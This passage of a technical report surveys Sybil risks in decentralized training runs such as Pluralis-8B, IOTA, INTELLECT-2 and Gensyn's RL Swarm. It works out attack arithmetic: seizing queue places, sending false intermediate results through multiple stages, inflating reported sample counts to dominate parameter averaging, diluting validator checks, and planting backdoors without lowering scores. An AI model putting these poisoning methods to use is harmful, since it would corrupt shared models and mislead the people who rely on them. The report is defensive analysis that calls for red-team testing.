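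The scarcest resource was a place in the run, which took at most 60 contributors at a time and reached that limit within two days of opening. Over the following weeks, 612 clients, counted by internet address, sent 3.3 million requests to join, and the authorizer rejected 99.98% of them, mostly because the run was full. Only 208 clients got in, typically after waiting 5.8 hours. Clients that gave up usually did so within minutes.

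Clients that keep asking such a queue for a place are more likely to get one, and asking is easy to automate. Machines left the run 607 times, or about 18 times a day once it was full. If honest machines kept leaving at that rate and an attacker's never left, an attacker who took every vacancy would hold half of the 60 places in a little over two days. A real attacker would take longer because it would have to compete with hundreds of other clients. It would also need 30 suitable machines or a way to make one machine pass for several. Counting internet addresses wouldn't reveal the takeover, because one person can use many addresses and a whole university can share one.

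A newcomer's parameters didn't count toward the average for its first 500 steps, or about eight hours at the run's overall pace. It only received updates for the first 400 steps, then processed data for the other 100. The wait is meant to bring an outdated copy of the model up to date, and nobody tests the newcomer's honesty during it. It slows down an attacker who has to return under a new account, but much less than BTARD's probation would.

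### What a contributor could damage

Pluralis-8B split the model into seven stages, and contributors could hold only the middle five. Pluralis ran the first and last stages, plus four machines in each of the middle stages. Only Pluralis's machines computed the averages that kept the copies of each stage alike. A contributor therefore could not announce a false average or change the final calculation of the loss.

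It could still send bad data into both. With about twelve contributors and four Pluralis machines in each middle stage, an attacker with one machine per stage would have 5 of the 60 places. Each piece of training data passes through one machine at every stage. If all machines are equally fast, the share that meets at least one of the attacker's is

$$1 - \left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^5 \approx 28\%$$

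The attacker could return false intermediate results for all of that data or only for rare examples that suit its purpose. At the $1.21 an hour that *SENTINEL* reported for a worker, the five machines would cost about $6 an hour.

The averaging step has a similar weakness. The machines average their parameters, weighting each machine by the number of samples it reports having processed. If 16 machines have each processed 100 samples but one reports 10,000, that machine gets 87% of the weight. The published procedure drops machines that respond too slowly but has no rule against extreme values, so it relies heavily on contributors running unmodified software.

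None of this seems to have happened. The loss fell steadily to 2.41, slightly above that of a comparison run in a data centre. When many contributors left at once, it recovered within a few thousand steps, which is good evidence that the system tolerates machines dropping out. Avraham and colleagues also cut off machines deliberately in their tests, but a machine that drops out is much easier to deal with than one that stays and sends false results.

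### IOTA

IOTA also splits the model among workers, but it pays them and checks a sample of their work. The company Macrocosmos runs it on Bittensor, which restricts the number of accounts by charging a fee and limiting places. Workers can register at any time, and a central program, the orchestrator, then assigns each one a layer of the model (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025, *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*).

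A validator picks a worker at random, repeats part of its training and compares the results by cosine similarity. The worker doesn't know when it is being checked, so it can't behave well only during checks. The validator can repeat the work because workers have to follow a prescribed calculation. Quinque and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents workers from improving the training method, which Gauntlet was designed to let them do.

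How soon a cheat gets caught depends on the number of accounts. If five validators each follow one of 200 workers per period, a worker has a 2.5% chance of being checked each period and goes 40 periods on average before the first check. If an attacker adds 200 more accounts, that average doubles to 80 periods, so the extra accounts protect one another by giving the validators more workers to check. Small deviations may pass even when checked, because the comparison must allow for slight differences between honest results.

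IOTA pays a fixed amount for each piece of work, so splitting one machine's work between two accounts doesn't raise the total pay. Proportional stake weighting is neutral to splitting in the same way. This neutrality removes the main financial reason to create Sybils, but it doesn't make them less useful for sabotage.

Quinque and colleagues also propose CLASP, which would estimate each worker's effect by comparing the losses on data that took different routes through the network. It might expose a worker whose results look acceptable but make the model worse. The first version of IOTA didn't include it. Without something like it, the system depends heavily on the orchestrator, which sees every interaction and could put an attacker's accounts together in one layer or warn them of a check.

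### INTELLECT-2 and Gensyn

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, in 2025. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers to problems and learns from those that score well. Outside workers generated the answers, but only trusted machines calculated the updates from them.

Workers sent a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values with each answer. A validator could check the fingerprint by running the finished answer through the model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it word by word. Prime Intellect calls this method TOPLOC. It allows for the small rounding differences between processors that make exact hashes unusable. An attacker gains little from a thousand accounts without the compute to generate genuine answers for all of them. The attacker might still bias the training by generating many answers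 and sending only the ones they like.

In Gensyn's RL Swarm, an application on the company's public test network from 2025, each participant trains its own model and learns partly from answers that others share, so there is no shared model for an attacker to capture. Someone with many accounts can't outvote others in an average, but can flood the network with bad answers. *Hail to the Thief* found that an attacker in this setting could corrupt most of what honest participants' models wrote. Each participant has to judge the answers it receives, so one dishonest judge harms mainly its own model. Gensyn's researchers developed refereed checking in Verde, but it applies to prescribed calculations and can't be used to determine whether a correctly computed answer is good to learn from.

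The table compares the runs. "Trusted party" means one that could spoil the result, or control who takes part, without the other participants' cooperation.

| Run | Worker entry | Validator entry | What limits identities | Remaining trusted party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet, 1.2 billion parameters | Open, with registration | Requires stake | Fee, places on the subnet, useful work | Validator with the most stake, cloud storage |
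| Covenant-72B | Open, at least eight B200s expected | Requires stake | As above, plus 20 selected per round | Validator that selects updates, cloud storage |
| INTELLECT-2 | Open for writing answers | Run by the project | Compute for genuine answers | Prime Intellect |
| IOTA | Open, with registration | Requires stake | Fee, places on the subnet, sampled checks | Operator of the orchestrator |
| RL Swarm | Open | Each participant judges for itself | Little beyond opening accounts and running the software | Gensyn, as operator of the test network |
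| Node-0 | Open after a software check | None for updates | Admission by the authorizer | Pluralis |
| Pluralis-8B | Open after hardware and software checks | None for updates | 60 places, suitable hardware | Pluralis |

Every run that trained a single shared model was more open about who could supply compute than about who could judge or combine the results. This makes a flood of worker accounts less dangerous, but it also means that the success of these runs is little evidence of whether a run could safely open both roles.

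### Fake hardware and damaged models

The best-known Sybil incident in this field involved hardware rental rather than training. In April 2024, io.net, a marketplace that pays people to rent out their graphics processors, reported that participants had connected large numbers of fake processors. The rewards for supplying hardware gave them a reason to fake it.

Falsely claiming to have hardware cheats whoever pays for it, but doesn't directly harm the model. A processor that doesn't exist can't return a correct gradient, so a run should detect the fraud once it demands real work and checks the result. The most dangerous source of harm to the model is a worker that has real processors and does most of its work well, which inspecting hardware wouldn't expose.

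Fake hardware can help an attacker sabotage a run that grants votes or places based on the hardware participants claim to have. Fifty fake processors could give an attacker fifty seats on a committee, or push honest applicants out of a queue. Fake hardware also inflates the sizes that such networks advertise.

No public report appears to document Sybils damaging a large open training run. Lidin and colleagues mention submissions that looked like copies, and Avraham and colleagues list modified software as one reason for turning clients away, but neither shows that one party controlled several accounts. Successful Sybils would look like ordinary contributors, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there were none. Models from these runs have also had little commercial value so far, and an attacker has more reason to corrupt a model that many people use.

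### Newer runs and missing tests

According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, the company finished training a larger model, Pluralis-13B, in September 2026, on 62.4 billion tokens of text. The run tested a new design in which workers pass intermediate results directly to one another. In Pluralis-8B, separate programs routed those results from one stage to the next. The change removes a central bottleneck, but it also removes a natural place for a verifier like the one *SENTINEL* puts between stages.

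According to Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*, IOTA started in June 2025 with a target of 15 billion parameters over five stages. The company now presents Orion-100B as the arrival of distributed training at a hundred billion parameters and credits Bittensor's adversarial setting with hardening the system. Workers who look for ways to get paid for less work do constantly test the scoring rule, and the designers learn from every trick they find. But such workers want the run to continue and have no reason to try a backdoor that earns them nothing.

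None of these runs has a published test in which independent researchers attack the live system, or a faithful copy, with many accounts. The simulations for Gauntlet covered one worker that had fallen three rounds behind and one that processed extra data. Quinque and colleagues call their findings preliminary. A useful test would give the attackers a fixed budget and let them register as many accounts as it would buy. The attackers would try to plant a backdoor without lowering their scores, and the researchers would report how many accounts it took, what the accounts cost and whether anyone noticed.
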